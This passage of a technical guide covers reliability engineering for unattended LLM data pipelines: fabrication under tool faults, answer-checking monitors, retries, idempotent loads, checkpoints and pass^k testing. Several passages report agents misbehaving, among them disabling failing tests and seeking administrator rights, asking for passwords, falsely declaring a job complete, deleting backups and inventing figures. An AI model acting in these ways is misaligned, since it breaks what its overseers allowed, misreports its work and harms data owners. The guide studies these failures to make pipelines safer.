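| Llama 3.1 70B | 33.0% | 18.7% | 48.4% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 62.9% | 19.0% | 18.1% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 18.9% | 25.9% | 55.2% |
| All four | 45.6% | 17.3% | 37.1% |

DeepSeek-V4 and Claude Haiku 4.5 gave correct answers about equally often, but Haiku fabricated results more than three times as often. A ranking by correct answers alone would not show this difference. It matters in an unattended pipeline because the next step can respond to a reported failure but will use a fabricated figure.

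The results also depended on the fault:

| Fault | What a retry returns | Correct | Fabricated | Honest failure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Partial data | Partial data again | 39.5% | 38.3% | 22.2% |
| Malformed output | The same corruption | 55.6% | 16.4% | 28.1% |
| Permission denied | The same error | 6.6% | 15.3% | 78.1% |
| Timeout | Success half the time | 60.0% | 14.7% | 25.3% |
| Network error | Success half the time | 58.3% | 13.9% | 27.8% |
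| Login required | The same error | 33.3% | 13.2% | 53.4% |
| Nonzero exit code | The same error | 55.6% | 11.1% | 33.3% |
| Not found | The same error | 58.6% | 11.1% | 30.3% |
| Database locked | Success half the time | 55.3% | 6.1% | 38.6% |

With the partial-data fault, the tool returned an incomplete result and no error message. In one run, an agent received half of the rows in a sales table and reported their sum, $32,000, as the total revenue. The correct total was $48,750. "Fabrication" is a strong word for this, because the agent did add up the rows it received. The fabrication category includes both invented figures and actual calculations on incomplete data.

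The 38.3% figure probably understates the danger of partial data, since the fault changed nothing in 84 of the 307 runs where it occurred, for example because the result had only one row.

When a file's permissions blocked access, the agents mostly admitted failure. They seldom found the correct answer, partly because the researchers had stopped them from changing the permissions. When DeepSeek-V4 could change them, its share of correct answers after this fault rose from 9.7% to 81.9%. Few offices would want an agent to do this, though, since someone may have restricted the file on purpose.

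Kaynar and colleagues conclude that the type of fault affects fabrication more than the model does. Fault type explained 6.1% of the variation in fabrication and the model explained 3.8%, so most of the variation depended on neither. The clear difference was between partial data and the other faults, which led to fabrication in 6% to 16% of runs. Among those, denied permission caused slightly more fabrication than a timeout did.

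### Why fabrication starts with the first bad result

Kaynar and colleagues found that agents that retried a failing call more times were less likely to invent an answer. Among runs with persistent faults, agents that retried a visibly failing call at most once fabricated in 20.7% of cases, compared with 7.0% for agents that retried it three or more times. The agents that retried three or more times admitted failure in 82.2% of cases.

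This comparison is less convincing than it looks because a call that returns partial data, the most dangerous fault, does not visibly fail, so runs with that fault automatically fall into the low-retry group. The researchers also counted how often agents repeated the faulty call itself after receiving partial or malformed data. Agents repeated it at most once in 554 of 609 runs, and 27.8% of those runs ended in fabrication. The researchers use the term "silent ingestion" for cases where an agent accepts bad data on first contact and bases its answer on them.

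The best evidence comes from an experiment that changed only what the faulty call returned. Models invented results in 35.2% of runs when the call returned partial data, in about 20% when it returned a valid but empty result, and in 16.0% when it returned a message that the data were unavailable. DeepSeek-V4 did so in 25% of runs with partial data and in none with the message. Llama 3.1 8B, the weakest model, did so almost as often with the message (33%) as with partial data (37%).

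Written reasoning helped agents notice bad data. Removing it left the share of correct answers unchanged but raised fabrication from 17.3% to 25.6%. Adding an instruction never to state a value that had not come from a tool lowered fabrication to 13.7% overall, but with partial data the rate was 40%, slightly higher than before. The instruction does not stop an agent from mistaking half a table for the whole table, because the values it reports still come from a tool.

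Repeating the call might not have revealed the problem either, because this fault returned partial data every time. A better defence is to compare the number of rows received with a count from another source.

### Checking answers against tool outputs

Kaynar and colleagues then added a Monitor, a second and stronger model (Claude Sonnet 4.6) that watches the run. After an error appears, it can send the agent corrective instructions. Before accepting the final answer, the Monitor also runs up to four checks:

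- Ordinary code extracts the main values from the answer and looks for them in the tool outputs.
- If the answer contains no value to check, the Monitor asks the agent to restate its result.
- For a sum, average or count, code recalculates the figure from the rows that the agent retrieved.
- The model checks whether the answer addresses the original question.

If an answer fails a check, the agent can revise it once. An early version had no checking code and used a model to judge whether the answer was fabricated. Of its 118 rejections, 46 were of wrong answers and 39 were of correct ones.

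The full Monitor cut fabrication from 17.3% to 10.8% and raised correct answers from 45.6% to 56.3%. Without the model's check on the question, fabrication was 13.4% and correct answers were 54.7%. The two Llama agents gained about 20 percentage points in correct answers, but Claude Haiku 4.5 lost 5.7 points, while its fabrication fell by 6.9 points. Some of the overall gain probably came from the stronger model's advice during the run, which took an average of 6.4 extra model calls.

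The Monitor helped least with partial data, where fabrication fell only from 38.3% to 32.1%. It runs only after an error appears, so it was never triggered in 224 of 324 runs. The recalculation can't help either, because if half the rows add up to $32,000, adding them again gives the same total.

### Online services that ignore or misread a filter

Partial data are not only a laboratory problem. *SilentProbe*, the study in which agents searched for information security under the wrong term, also shows how real online services return wrong data without an error. Its opening example is a service for finding people by job and company size. All four of these requests returned the status code for success:

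| Seniority | Company size | Records found |
|---|---|---|
| `vp` | `51,200` | 28,417 |
| `vice_president` | `51,200` | 0 |
| `vp` | `51-200` | 160,884 |
| `vp` | Left out | 160,884 |

The service recognised only the code `vp`, so `vice_president` matched nobody. It required a comma in the size range and ignored the version with a hyphen, so the last two counts are identical. A careful user might question the zero, but 160,884 records look like a normal result.

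The researchers sent deliberately altered requests to services from 27 companies. When a service's machine-readable description, or schema, defined the permitted values, all 111 bad requests produced errors. When only a sentence of text described those values, 44 of 61 failed without an error.

All requests passed through an intermediary called Monid, whose software raised 110 of the 111 errors. The comparison therefore mostly shows that a validator can enforce a rule only if the schema contains it. The researchers disclose an affiliation with Monid. They also examined 2,501 public service descriptions from other sources, and 40.1% stated at least one rule in text but not in the schema.

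Twelve models then used some of these services. The description of one field gave only one of the 18 accepted terms as an example, and the models chose a wrong term in all 88 attempts. After the researchers put the full list in the schema, the models made no such errors in 89 attempts.

In 41% of runs that ended with an empty reply from the tool, the agent told the user that no such records existed. In 12%, it invented a figure. One answer stated that 5 to 7 million engineers work at US companies.

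Some models instead changed the request to fit the documented options. A car-sales service accepted `cpo` for certified pre-owned cars, but its description listed only `used` and `new`. When users asked for certified pre-owned cars, the models sent `used` in all 23 attempts and received 21 plausible but wrong listings.

### Correct results, wrong report

A correct program can still lead to a wrong report. In the clinical study, the summaries nearly always matched the logs, but one didn't mention that the original script had crashed and the results came from a corrected rerun. *Beyond fabrication* (2026) found more discrepancies in research papers written by nine AI agents. One paper reported ten repetitions when the records showed nine. An automated judge found mismatches between paper and code in 0% of its checks for the best agent, 16% and 28% for the next two, and 56% to 84% for the other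 six. Values typed into the code instead of calculated were rare, at 1%.

An agent may also detect a problem and then ignore it in the report. The tasks in *DMAIC-Bench* (2026) include points where the evidence is invalid and the agent should stop. Experts estimated that reports relied on the invalid evidence at 47% of these points (interval 31% to 61%). Three language models judging the same reports agreed only moderately with the experts, so a model is an uncertain substitute for an expert reviewer.

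### Which checks catch which errors

The unemployment example can show how four common checks differ. Recalculation computes the answer again from the rows the program used. Row counts and invariants test facts that should hold throughout, such as a total that a join must not change. A comparison with source values checks the answer against a figure from elsewhere, such as an official publication. In an independent reanalysis, another person or model answers the same question from the original data.

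| Error | Recalculation | Row counts and invariants | Comparison with a published rate | Independent reanalysis |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Population used as denominator | Misses it | Miss it | Catches it | Catches it unless it makes the same choice |
| North counted three times | Misses it | Catch it | Catches it if the tolerance is small | Usually catches it |
| Missing count replaced by 0 | Misses it | Catch it if they include missing values | Catches it | Usually catches it |
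| Half of the rows never arrived | Misses it | Catch it if the expected number is known | Catches it if the rate changes noticeably | Misses it if it uses the same incomplete file |
| Figure invented by the model | Catches it | Miss it | May miss a good guess | Catches it |

Recalculation can also reject correct answers. Kaynar and colleagues' code sometimes calculated something other than what the task required, for instance when the answer was a total converted into another unit.

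Row counts can match by coincidence. Suppose `centres.csv` has two job centres in the South and none in the North. The join then drops the North and duplicates the South's row, so the table has two rows before and after. Total unemployment also stays at 120, because each region has 60. Only the labour force changes, from 1,800 to 2,000. Checking the region names directly is safer. With `validate="one_to_one"`, `pandas` stops if a region appears twice in either table, but finding missing regions requires a separate check.

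The harness can check whether a service applied a filter by sending the same request without the filter and comparing the results. If both requests return the same number of records, such as 160,884, the service probably ignored the filter. This test needs a large result, and several services in *SilentProbe* returned only 2 to 50 rows, too few to show whether the filter had worked.

A published figure is a useful check only if it measures the same thing, and a new analysis may have no published counterpart. Last month's value can serve instead, but this comparison will miss an error that was already there last month and may flag a real change as an error. Definitions also need a second source, and the successful runs in *Argo-Bench* checked theirs against one.

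One check for leakage is to shuffle the labels and rerun the whole analysis, which should reduce accuracy to the level of guessing. If accuracy stays higher, the test rows have probably influenced the choice of columns or another earlier step. Shuffling does not reveal a column that contains the answer in another form, because it also breaks the link between that column and the labels. *Sanity Checks for Agentic Data Science*, by Rewolinski, Zane and colleagues, proposes related tests that alter the data slightly to see whether an agent can distinguish a real pattern from noise.

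A harness can find columns that give away the answer by tracing where each one came from and checking whether it existed at the time of the prediction. *LeakBench* (2026), a test of clinical prediction agents, found that this method still worked after the leaking columns were renamed, while a filter based on column names failed. But the method relies on the declared origin of each column, so a false declaration can defeat it. It also does not cover leakage from the agent's own preprocessing code.

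Independent reanalysis can catch the widest range of errors, but running the same agent again is not independent. In the clinical study, all six runs in two modes used the wrong inequality, so a majority vote among them would have confirmed the wrong number of eyes. Suppose each program answers 20% of questions incorrectly, and every program misreads the same 15% of all questions in the same way. If the harness accepts an answer only when two programs agree, about 17% of accepted answers are still wrong. Using a different model or a human analyst helps only if they do not share the misreading.

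Human reviewers also need good records. *DiscoveryAgent* (2026) planted errors in a paper and gave two groups of reviewers an hour to find them. One group had auditing support that linked the paper to the code and research records, and 14 of the 33 problems they reported matched a planted error, compared with 1 of 21 for the group that had only the code.

Checks during the run can reduce silent errors, which are wrong answers that look normal, but many remain. Yan and colleagues built RADAR, a system that looks for suspect analytical choices even when the code has run successfully. On 1,054 tasks, the DS-STAR agent made 405 silent errors and delivered no result in 84 runs. With RADAR, there were 289 silent errors (27% of tasks) and 24 runs with no result.

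## Retry limits, checkpoints and safe repetition

When a program crashes or a check rejects its result, the harness can run the same program again, request a new one, switch to another data source or stop. A retry policy makes this choice according to the type of fault:

| Fault | Examples | Response |
|---|---|---|
| Transient | A web service times out; a database is locked | Repeat the same call after a delay |
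| Program error | The generated code crashes, breaks a rule or fails a check | Request a new or repaired program |
| Persistent | A service requires a login; a file never arrived | Use an approved alternative or stop |
| Unknown outcome | The connection drops after the program has sent a payment or a message | Find out what happened before doing anything else |

The error message doesn't always identify the category. A `FileNotFoundError` is a program error if the model mistyped the path, but a persistent fault if the data provider never delivered the file. The harness can distinguish the two by checking its list of input files. A timeout can also have different causes. It may not recur if a web service was slow to respond and the program retries a minute later, but it will recur if the program's own calculation is too slow.

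For a transient fault, the delay should grow with each retry, for example from 5 to 10 to 20 seconds. If each retry has a 50% chance of success, roughly as in the experiment by Kaynar and colleagues, at least one of three will succeed 87.5% of the time. Jarmak warns that unrestricted retries add load when a service has the least spare capacity. Adding a random amount to each delay helps prevent many pipelines that failed together from retrying at the same time.

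Retry limits also multiply when several layers of software each retry. Suppose a download library makes three attempts per call, the harness runs each program three times, and the model writes three programs. One dead link can then cause 27 requests. Only one layer should repeat calls.

### The policy as a procedure

In the following Python-style pseudocode, `classify` is ordinary software that sorts the outcome into the categories above, and `escalate` stops the run and reports the problem to a person.

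```python
def run_stage(stage):
    program, programs = write(stage), 1
    source, repeats = stage.sources.pop(0), 0
    while True:
        result = run(program, source, new_workspace())
        fault = classify(stage, result)        # also applies the stage's checks
        if fault is None:
            return save(result)
        if fault == "transient" and repeats < 3:
            sleep(5 * 2 ** repeats)            # 5, 10, then 20 seconds
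            repeats += 1
        elif fault == "program" and programs < 3:
            program, programs = rewrite(stage, result), programs + 1
        elif fault in ("transient", "persistent") and stage.sources:
            source, repeats = stage.sources.pop(0), 0
        else:
            return escalate(stage, result)
```

If a transient fault continues after the allowed repeats, the harness treats it as persistent and moves to the next approved source, if there is one. If the outcome is unknown, no retry rule applies and the harness refers the case straight to a person. With two sources, a stage can run at most ten times, but ten runs of 300 seconds would take 50 minutes, so the whole pipeline also needs a deadline.

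Three programs, the original and two repairs, is a reasonable limit because the first two repairs brought most of the gain in the experiments on error feedback. Gendreau-Distler and colleagues allowed five corrections in their largest experiment after preliminary tests showed that further attempts rarely helped and used much more computing.

Suppose the unemployment office now receives a monthly file covering 1,000 districts. The first stage downloads the file, the second calculates the rates, and the third adds them to a shared database table. One failed run could go like this:

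| Run | Stage | What happens | Fault | Next action |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Download | The main server times out | Transient | Wait 5 seconds |
| 2 | Download | The main server times out | Transient | Wait 10 seconds |
| 3 | Download | The server demands a login | Persistent | Switch to the approved mirror |
| 4 | Download | 1,000 rows arrive | None | Save the file |
| 5 | Calculate | `KeyError: 'labor_force'` | Program error | Request a new program |
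| 6 | Calculate | 1,000 rates pass the checks | None | Save the rates |
| 7 | Load | The connection drops after the program sends the rows | Unknown outcome | Escalate |

Repeating the load in run 7 may be harmful, unlike repeating a download. A simpler policy would have repeated it anyway, because the dropped connection looks much like the timeouts in runs 1 and 2.

### When repetition does damage

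Suppose the model wrote the load like this, with one month, district and rate in each row:

```python
with db:
    db.executemany("INSERT INTO rates VALUES (?, ?, ?)", rows)
```

If the database saved the rows before the connection dropped, the table already contains 1,000 rows for November. Running the program again raises that to 2,000. No error occurs, and the average rate stays the same because every district appears twice, so only a count or a total would reveal the mistake.

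An idempotent load leaves the same table however often it runs:

```python
with db:
    db.execute("DELETE FROM rates WHERE month = ?", [month])
    db.executemany("INSERT INTO rates VALUES (?, ?, ?)", rows)
```

This version deletes any earlier rows for the month before it adds the new ones. The line `with db` makes the two commands a single transaction. The database carries out both or neither, so a crash between them can't leave November empty. After five runs the table still has 1,000 rows for November. With this load, the harness could have treated the dropped connection in run 7 as transient and tried again.

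The value of `month` has to come from the data file. If it comes from the computer's clock, a load that fails on 30 November and reruns on 1 December will delete nothing and add the November rows a second time. Models often make this kind of mistake, as the *ArrivalBench* tests showed. A database rule that allows each district only once per month is a good second defence because it turns a duplicate load into a visible error.

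An idempotent program can still produce wrong results. If it calculates rates with the wrong denominator, each rerun will overwrite the table with the same wrong rates.

For some actions, a program can't delete the earlier result before trying again. Jarmak describes a worker that sends a code-hosting service a request to merge a change, then stops before recording the reply. The step is still marked unfinished, so the harness sends the request again. The usual protection is an idempotency key, a label that the program sends with the request. The service stores the key, and if the same key arrives again, it returns the first result without repeating the action.

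The idempotency key has to identify the piece of work, for example `load-rates-2026-11`, because a key that identifies only the user could block a second, legitimate request. It also has to stay the same on every retry, since a new key for each attempt gives no protection against repeating the work. The service must claim the key before it acts, or two simultaneous requests with the same key could both go through.

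If a service doesn't support such keys, the harness can record the intended action before taking it and the result afterwards. If the result is missing, the outcome is unknown. In a demonstration by Jarmak, an unprotected pipeline that was killed between these two points requested the same merge twice and reported success. The protected version requested it once, alerted a person and marked the run as failed. The failure report was more useful because it showed that the state of the merge was uncertain.

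Only the few steps that change something outside the workspace need these protections. Repeating other steps, such as reading a file, calculating a rate or drawing a chart, only takes time. Each outside change should be a step of its own. In one of Jarmak's own systems, a harmless read shared a step with an irreversible change. When the read failed, the system permanently marked the whole step as finished and stopped reporting work that it had never done.

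### Checkpoints, clean workspaces and atomic writes

A checkpoint is a saved state from which a run can continue. In the failed run above, the downloaded file and the calculated rates are checkpoints, so the next run can start at the loading step. The harness should store each checkpoint with a fingerprint of its input, the program that produced it and the library versions, and reuse it only if all of these still match. Otherwise, the pipeline could load the old rates even after a corrected November file arrived.

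Many deployed agents lose their saved state. *Built to Remember, Shipped to Forget* (Mastouri, Ksontini and Barrak, 2026) examined 433 open-source systems that run in containers and are built on LangGraph, a framework for AI agents. Of the 265 that needed to keep state between requests, 37.4% would lose it when the process restarted and 41.5% when the platform replaced the container. Platforms routinely replace containers, for instance during a software update.

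LangGraph's production server allows up to 180 seconds to finish running work after a stop signal, but Docker, a common container platform, kills the process after 10 seconds by default, so work that needs longer can be cut off. Mastouri and colleagues tested predictions of problems like this by triggering restarts and similar events in 12 of the systems, and 14 of the 16 predicted problems occurred.

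Saving state also doesn't prevent a system from repeating steps. According to LangGraph's documentation, resuming a run may execute finished steps again, which could send a second email or charge a card twice. Of the 433 systems, 87 both acted on the outside world and resumed or retried their work.

A checkpoint preserves any mistakes made before it was saved. *SecondChance* (2026), a test of how well agents recover from errors, uses this deliberately. For each run, it restores a verified copy of a saved state that still contains the original error, and the agent has to deal with it. In a pipeline, if the second stage saved rates with the wrong denominator, every restart from that checkpoint will load the wrong rates. The harness has to go back to the last checkpoint before the error, so it needs to keep more than the latest one.

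Half-written files are another danger. If a program crashes while writing `rates.csv`, the file may contain a normal header and 600 of its 1,000 rows, and the next stage will read it without complaint. Partial data of this kind led to more fabricated answers than any other fault that Kaynar and colleagues tested. An atomic write avoids the problem:

```python
df.to_csv("rates.csv.tmp", index=False)
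os.replace("rates.csv.tmp", "rates.csv")
```

The program writes to a temporary file and renames it to `rates.csv` only when it is complete. On a single disk, the rename happens in one step, so `rates.csv` is always either missing, the old version or the complete new version.

Each new program should also start in a clean workspace that contains only the approved inputs. Otherwise the second program might read a `clean.csv` left behind by the first, and its success would depend on a file that won't exist in later runs. The failed workspace is worth keeping elsewhere for diagnosis. Jarmak reports a practitioner's account of an agent that resumed a failed job and found a tidy folder and a task list with most items ticked, although the earlier attempt had changed nothing. The agent ticked the remaining items and declared the job complete, again without changing anything. Checking the output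 files would have exposed the mistake.

### What undo cannot reach

Undo, or rollback, restores an earlier state of something the harness controls, such as a folder or a database table. It works well for a workspace that the harness copied beforehand, but has no effect on messages already sent. According to IANS's *Anthropic says Claude AI took unintended actions on US government websites* (2026), Claude Haiku 4.5 sent a local police department a tip in which it claimed to have seen someone near a homicide. Restoring the model's workspace would not have withdrawn the tip.

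Effects outside the program cannot be fully undone, but a second action, such as a refund or a correction notice, can offset them. This is called compensation, and it is imperfect because people may already have acted on the wrong figures. It is safer for the earlier stages to produce only drafts, and for all sending and publishing to happen in the last stage, after every check has passed.

Undo also fails if the agent can destroy the backup. Jarmak describes a practitioner's report from spring 2026 in which an agent deleted a production database in nine seconds. The backups were lost too, because the agent's credentials gave access to both. An analysis agent rarely needs more than read access to its source data, and it should never hold credentials that can delete backups.

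### Workflow managers

A workflow manager is software that runs the steps of a pipeline in a fixed order. Snakemake, the one behind the Higgs boson pipeline, works from rules such as this:

```
rule rates:
    input: "work/labour.csv"
    output: "work/rates.csv"
    script: "generated/rates.py"
```

People write the Snakemake rules, and the model writes only the script. Snakemake derives the order from the file names, so a rule that needs `rates.csv` runs after the rule that produces it. If the output already exists and is newer than the input, Snakemake skips the step, so finished outputs serve as checkpoints. The model can't skip a stage, add one or run the load before the calculation.

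Even with the fixed order, the results of Gendreau-Distler and colleagues varied from run to run because the model could write a different program each time. For a monthly report, the harness can remove most of this variation by saving the accepted program, rerunning it each month, and calling the model only when the program fails or the task changes.

A fixed order suits an analysis whose steps people already know. *AI Agents Can Already Autonomously Perform Experimental High Energy Physics* (2026) proposes a freer design for particle physics, in which several agents review each other's work and a person intervenes only once, before the analysis uses the data that could reveal the result. The agents have more room to find a better method, but the design relies on their reviews to catch errors.

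Workflow engines also keep a durable record of every attempt, so another machine can take over after a crash. To decide whether a pipeline needs a workflow engine, Jarmak suggests asking whether a crash would lose valuable work, whether the pipeline waits for outside events such as a person's approval, and whether it does anything irreversible. If all three answers are no, a timer and a lock that prevents overlapping runs are enough.

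For pipelines that need an engine, the gain can be large. Netflix reported that transient failures caused about 4% of its cloud deployments to fail before it adopted one, and 0.0001% afterward. Netflix measured this itself and changed several things at once, so the engine may not account for the whole drop.

### Checks between stages in a data-processing system

A fixed order requires a person to know the stages in advance. *Autonomous Data Processing using Meta-Agents* (Khurana, 2026) describes ADP-MA, a system that plans its own stages and checks the data between them. Three permanent components, called meta-agents, oversee the work. The Orchestrator summarises the data, the Architect plans the stages, and the Monitor applies fixed rules without calling a language model. Temporary agents write and run the code for each stage.

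Every new program runs first on 10 rows, then 100, then 1,000 and finally all the data. If it fails at any size, the model gets the traceback and revises the program, by default up to three times. Small samples can mislead when a stage joins two tables, because 10 rows from each may have no region in common.

Each stage also has a contract that specifies which columns the stage needs, which it must add or keep, which values are permitted, and whether the number of rows should increase, decrease or stay the same. The Architect writes these contracts, so if it misreads the task, the error can end up in both the program and its contract.

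After each stage, the Monitor compares the output with these thresholds, which Khurana tuned on 30 tasks:

| Change in the data | Warning | Critical |
|---|---|---|
| Rows lost | 30% | 90% |
| Rows gained | 500% | None |
| Rise in missing values | 20 percentage points | None |

In one task, the system had to combine three files of hourly measurements of the Earth's magnetic field. The files had no header row, so `pandas` used the first row of data as column names, and the join matched the wrong rows. The table had already grown 260-fold at 100 rows. The Monitor raised a warning, the Architect added instructions for files without headers, and the next program worked. A language model checking the faulty table might well have accepted it, because the columns looked plausible.

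The same thresholds would miss the duplicate load in the unemployment pipeline, since an increase from 1,000 rows to 2,000 is only 100%. A contract that requires exactly one row per district and month would catch it. General thresholds are useful for new tasks, but a pipeline that runs every month can have much stricter ones.

When revisions don't help, ADP-MA backtracks. It discards the failed stage's output, restores the table from the previous stage and plans the failed stage again. After two such failures, it returns to the original data summary and writes a new plan, keeping the list of past errors to avoid choosing the same approach again. One task was to count the large modern cities close to ancient Roman ones. ADP-MA first planned this as a simple filter, and 11 revisions of the code failed. Its second plan, which started by calculating the distances between the two sets of cities,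 succeeded.

Across 556 test tasks, 65% succeeded on the first attempt, 82% after one revision, 91% after two and 95% after three. These figures probably count programs that ran, not correct answers. Based on its scores on the four sets of tasks, the system got about 71% of answers correct overall with the model DeepSeek-3.2.

Extra components can also make a system less accurate. On 100 simple database questions, ADP-MA answered 61% correctly with all its components and 68% without the Architect's criticism of its own plan, a somewhat larger difference than the normal variation between runs. The criticism had led to defensive changes that introduced new errors. Without criticism or revisions, the system answered 64% correctly and took 25 seconds per task instead of 357. The tables in this test were too small to need trial runs on samples, so the evidence for such runs comes mostly from individual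 cases like the magnetic-field task.

### Recovery in real use

Most agent software now offers some way to resume, undo or interrupt a run. *Exercised, Rarely Recovered* (Hapuarachchi, November 2026) reviewed public evidence on whether these features work in 50 systems: 26 coding harnesses such as Claude Code, 12 longer-running agent platforms and 12 research prototypes. It found 128 reports of someone using a recovery feature in a real run, counting at most one for each combination of system and feature. Only 19 reports described a full recovery, while 54 described a partial recovery and 45 a failure. The other 10 were unclear.

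| Feature | Reports | Full recoveries |
|---|---|---|
| Resuming from a checkpoint | 27 | 1 |
| Undo or rollback | 15 | 1 |
| Human approval or interruption | 22 | 7 |
| Logs used for repair | 25 | 7 |
| Retries, sandboxes and automatic checks | 39 | 3 |

Users lost work even when some features did what their builders intended. One person used the undo command in Aider, a coding assistant, to reverse a bad edit and also lost their own unsaved changes. In Kilo Code, another coding assistant, undo reversed the main agent's edits but not its helper agents' edits. A user of Google's Gemini CLI chose "allow always" when an installation got stuck, and the agent then ran a command that deleted home folders.

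None of the 38 harnesses and platforms offered compensation, meaning a way to offset an agent's effects on outside systems, though two could clean up their own records after a failed step. Experiments had tested compensation in three research prototypes, but Hapuarachchi found no report of anyone using it in practice.

These figures are not success rates, because for 98 of the 128 reports the only user evidence came from GitHub issue trackers, where people mostly post when something breaks, not when a run resumes normally. The true share of full recoveries is therefore probably higher than 19 in 128 (15%), but nobody can tell from these data how much higher.

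The comparison between features may be biased too. None of the 25 reports about logs described an outright failure, perhaps because people mention a log only when it helped them. AI agents also did the first sort of the reports, although Hapuarachchi then checked every label against its source. Still, the failures listed in the review happened to real users, which is a good reason to test resume and undo before relying on them.

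### When an agent should stop

In the retry procedure above, the harness controls when to stop. Many agents decide this for themselves, and they often continue for far too long. *Knowing When to Stop* (Chen, Zhao and colleagues, October 2026) tested eight models on 102 software repair tasks and deliberately broke the environment in 12 ways. Some faults were temporary, while others, such as a read-only folder, needed outside help. Each agent had at most 80 steps. The researchers marked the step at which the agent had enough evidence to conclude that it could not fix the problem alone.

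With persistent faults, 98.6% of runs reached that point, after about 7.5 steps on average. The agents then made another 38.9 tool calls on average, and a third of the runs used all 80 steps. In one run, it was clear by the fifth step that Gemini 3.5 Flash had no permission to edit the source folder. The model kept trying to write to the folder, attempted to gain administrator rights, disabled the failing test and stopped only when it ran out of steps.

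Giving the agents a tool for requesting human help, along with instructions on when to use it, changed this considerably:

| With persistent faults | Without the tool | With the tool |
|---|---|---|
| Average tool calls after sufficient evidence | 38.9 | 17.5 |
| Runs that used up their steps | 34.0% | 6.7% |
| Runs with an unsafe request after sufficient evidence | 3.89% | 0.68% |

The agents could already end a run by reporting unverified work, so being able to stop doesn't by itself explain the gain. The experiment can't separate the effect of the tool from the effect of the instructions.

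The tool also caused a few agents to give up too early. In ten runs, the agent asked for help and submitted an empty repair after the sandbox had failed twice, although the next call would have worked. A harness can prevent this by retrying calls that fail transiently, so that the first two failures never reach the model.

Some models rarely used the tool to request help. Qwen3-Coder-30B did so in only about a fifth of the runs with persistent faults. The researchers then added a simple monitor that checked for telltale sequences, such as a refused edit followed by a refused permission change, and prompted the model to review its remaining options. On a new set of tasks, requests for help rose from 16.3% to 42.5%. When a script then removed the obstacle, completed repairs rose from 7.6% to 21.8%. The monitor had almost no effect on tasks without a fault.

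When faults persisted, every unsafe request the researchers detected came after the agent had enough evidence to stop. These included requests to guess passwords, read protected credentials and disable tests. Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) describes similar behaviour on real websites, where Claude worked around restrictions to reach data that required a token or a fee. The harness needs to limit the agent's permissions as well as its retries, because a retry budget doesn't restrict which actions the agent can attempt.

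Stopping on time is useful only if the next person can take over. A language model judged 74.1% of the agents' requests for help sufficient to act on. Nearly all of them described the obstacle and the help needed, but 35.7% left out part of what the agent had already finished or checked. A harness can fill in those fields from its own records. For the failed load in the unemployment pipeline, the request could look like this:

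```
Problem:     Connection dropped after the load sent 1,000 rows for 2026-11
Finished:    Download and calculation; all 1,000 rates passed the checks
Not known:   Whether the database saved the rows
Needed:      Count the rows for 2026-11 in the table "rates"
To continue: If the count is 0, run the load again
             If it is 1,000, mark the load as finished
```

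## How to test whether a pipeline can run unattended

Suppose an office tries out two pipelines on 1,000 requests each, with up to three attempts per request. Both finish 97% of the time. These invented figures show how much they could still differ:

| | Pipeline A | Pipeline B |
|---|---|---|
| First program ran | 930 | 600 |
| A program ran within three attempts | 970 | 970 |
| Correct results | 950 | 780 |
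| Silent errors | 20 | 190 |
| Honest failures (the run reports that it has no result) | 30 | 30 |
| Computing cost per run | $0.20 | $0.35 |
| Worst failure | Overwrote two years of published rates | Sent an empty report |

Both pipelines have a 97% success rate, but almost one in five of B's results is wrong. B also needs a retry for 40% of requests, which often means its first prompt lacks information. A matches or beats B in every row except the last, but that row could be a good reason to reject A.

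A pipeline's cost should be measured per correct result. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* divides the total cost of all runs, including failed attempts, recovery and human review, by the number of successes. For pipeline B, computing alone costs $0.45 per correct result. If staff time on the failed runs costs another $1,000, the total rises to $1.73 per correct result. Failed runs can also use more computing than successful ones. In *Evaluating LLM Agents on Automated Software Analysis Tasks* (Bouzenia, Cadar and Pradel, 2026), they took about four times as long and cost 27% more.

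### Success every time: pass^k

Pass^k is the probability that all $k$ attempts at a task succeed. *τ-bench* (2024), a set of simulated customer-service tasks, introduced it for work that requires consistency. If each attempt succeeds independently with probability $p$,

$$\text{pass}^k = p^k.$$

If each run succeeds independently with probability $p = 0.9$, the chance that all $k = 8$ runs succeed (pass^k) is 43%, while the chance that at least one succeeds (pass@k) is above 99.99999%. Pass@k suits a programmer who can test eight programs and keep one that works. An office that publishes a new figure every morning needs pass^k, because every morning's run has to be right.

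To estimate pass^k for a task, the tester makes $n$ runs, counts the successes $c$, and calculates the share of groups of $k$ runs that contain only successes:

$$\frac{\binom{c}{k}}{\binom{n}{k}}.$$

With nine successes in ten runs and $k = 8$, nine of the 45 possible groups of eight runs leave out the failed run, so the estimate is 20%. Putting the measured success rate into $p^k$ would give 43%. *A Hierarchical Statistical Framework for Evaluating Agent Reliability* (Milletarì and Kundu, 2026) explains that this shortcut gives too high an estimate on average because it can count the same successful run several times.

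The tester then averages the estimates over all tasks, as with pass@k. If the average success rate is 90%, pass^8 can be anywhere from 43% to 90%. It is 43% if every task succeeds 90% of the time, and 90% if nine tasks in ten always succeed and the tenth always fails. The second case is much easier to manage because the builder can find the failing tasks and give them to a person.

Results from *FinancialAuditBench* (2026), which ran each of its financial audit tasks eight times, show how far models with similar averages can differ:

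| Model | One run succeeds | All eight runs succeed |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 69% | 44% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 44% | 13% |
| Kimi K3 | 29% | 0% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 28% | 18% |

If all tasks were equally hard for Claude Opus 5.5, it would have succeeded in all eight runs only 5% of the time. It did so more often than that, so its failures came mostly from particular tasks. Kimi K3 did slightly better than Gemini 3.8 Flash on a single run, but solved no task reliably.

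The gap between succeeding at least once and succeeding every time grows with more runs. On the 507 business tasks in *One Success Isn't Reliability* (2026), Kimi K3 succeeded at least once in 20 runs on 93.9% of tasks, but its pass^20, the estimated chance that all 20 runs succeed, was 17.6%. Even that is probably too high, because the paper raised each task's success rate to the 20th power, which gives a task with 19 successes a score of 36% instead of zero.

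### Faults and changed inputs

Running the same request many times measures only random variation. A pipeline that works every time on the November file may still break on the December one, so the tester also has to change the inputs and inject faults. For the unemployment pipeline, the tests could include:

| Test | Acceptable outcome |
|---|---|
| Same request, ten times | The same rates each time |
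| Request in different words | The same rates |
| Columns in a different order | The same rates |
| First two downloads time out | The same rates, after retries |
| Server sends half the rows without an error | Stops and reports missing rows |
| One region has more unemployed people than its labour force | Stops and names the region |

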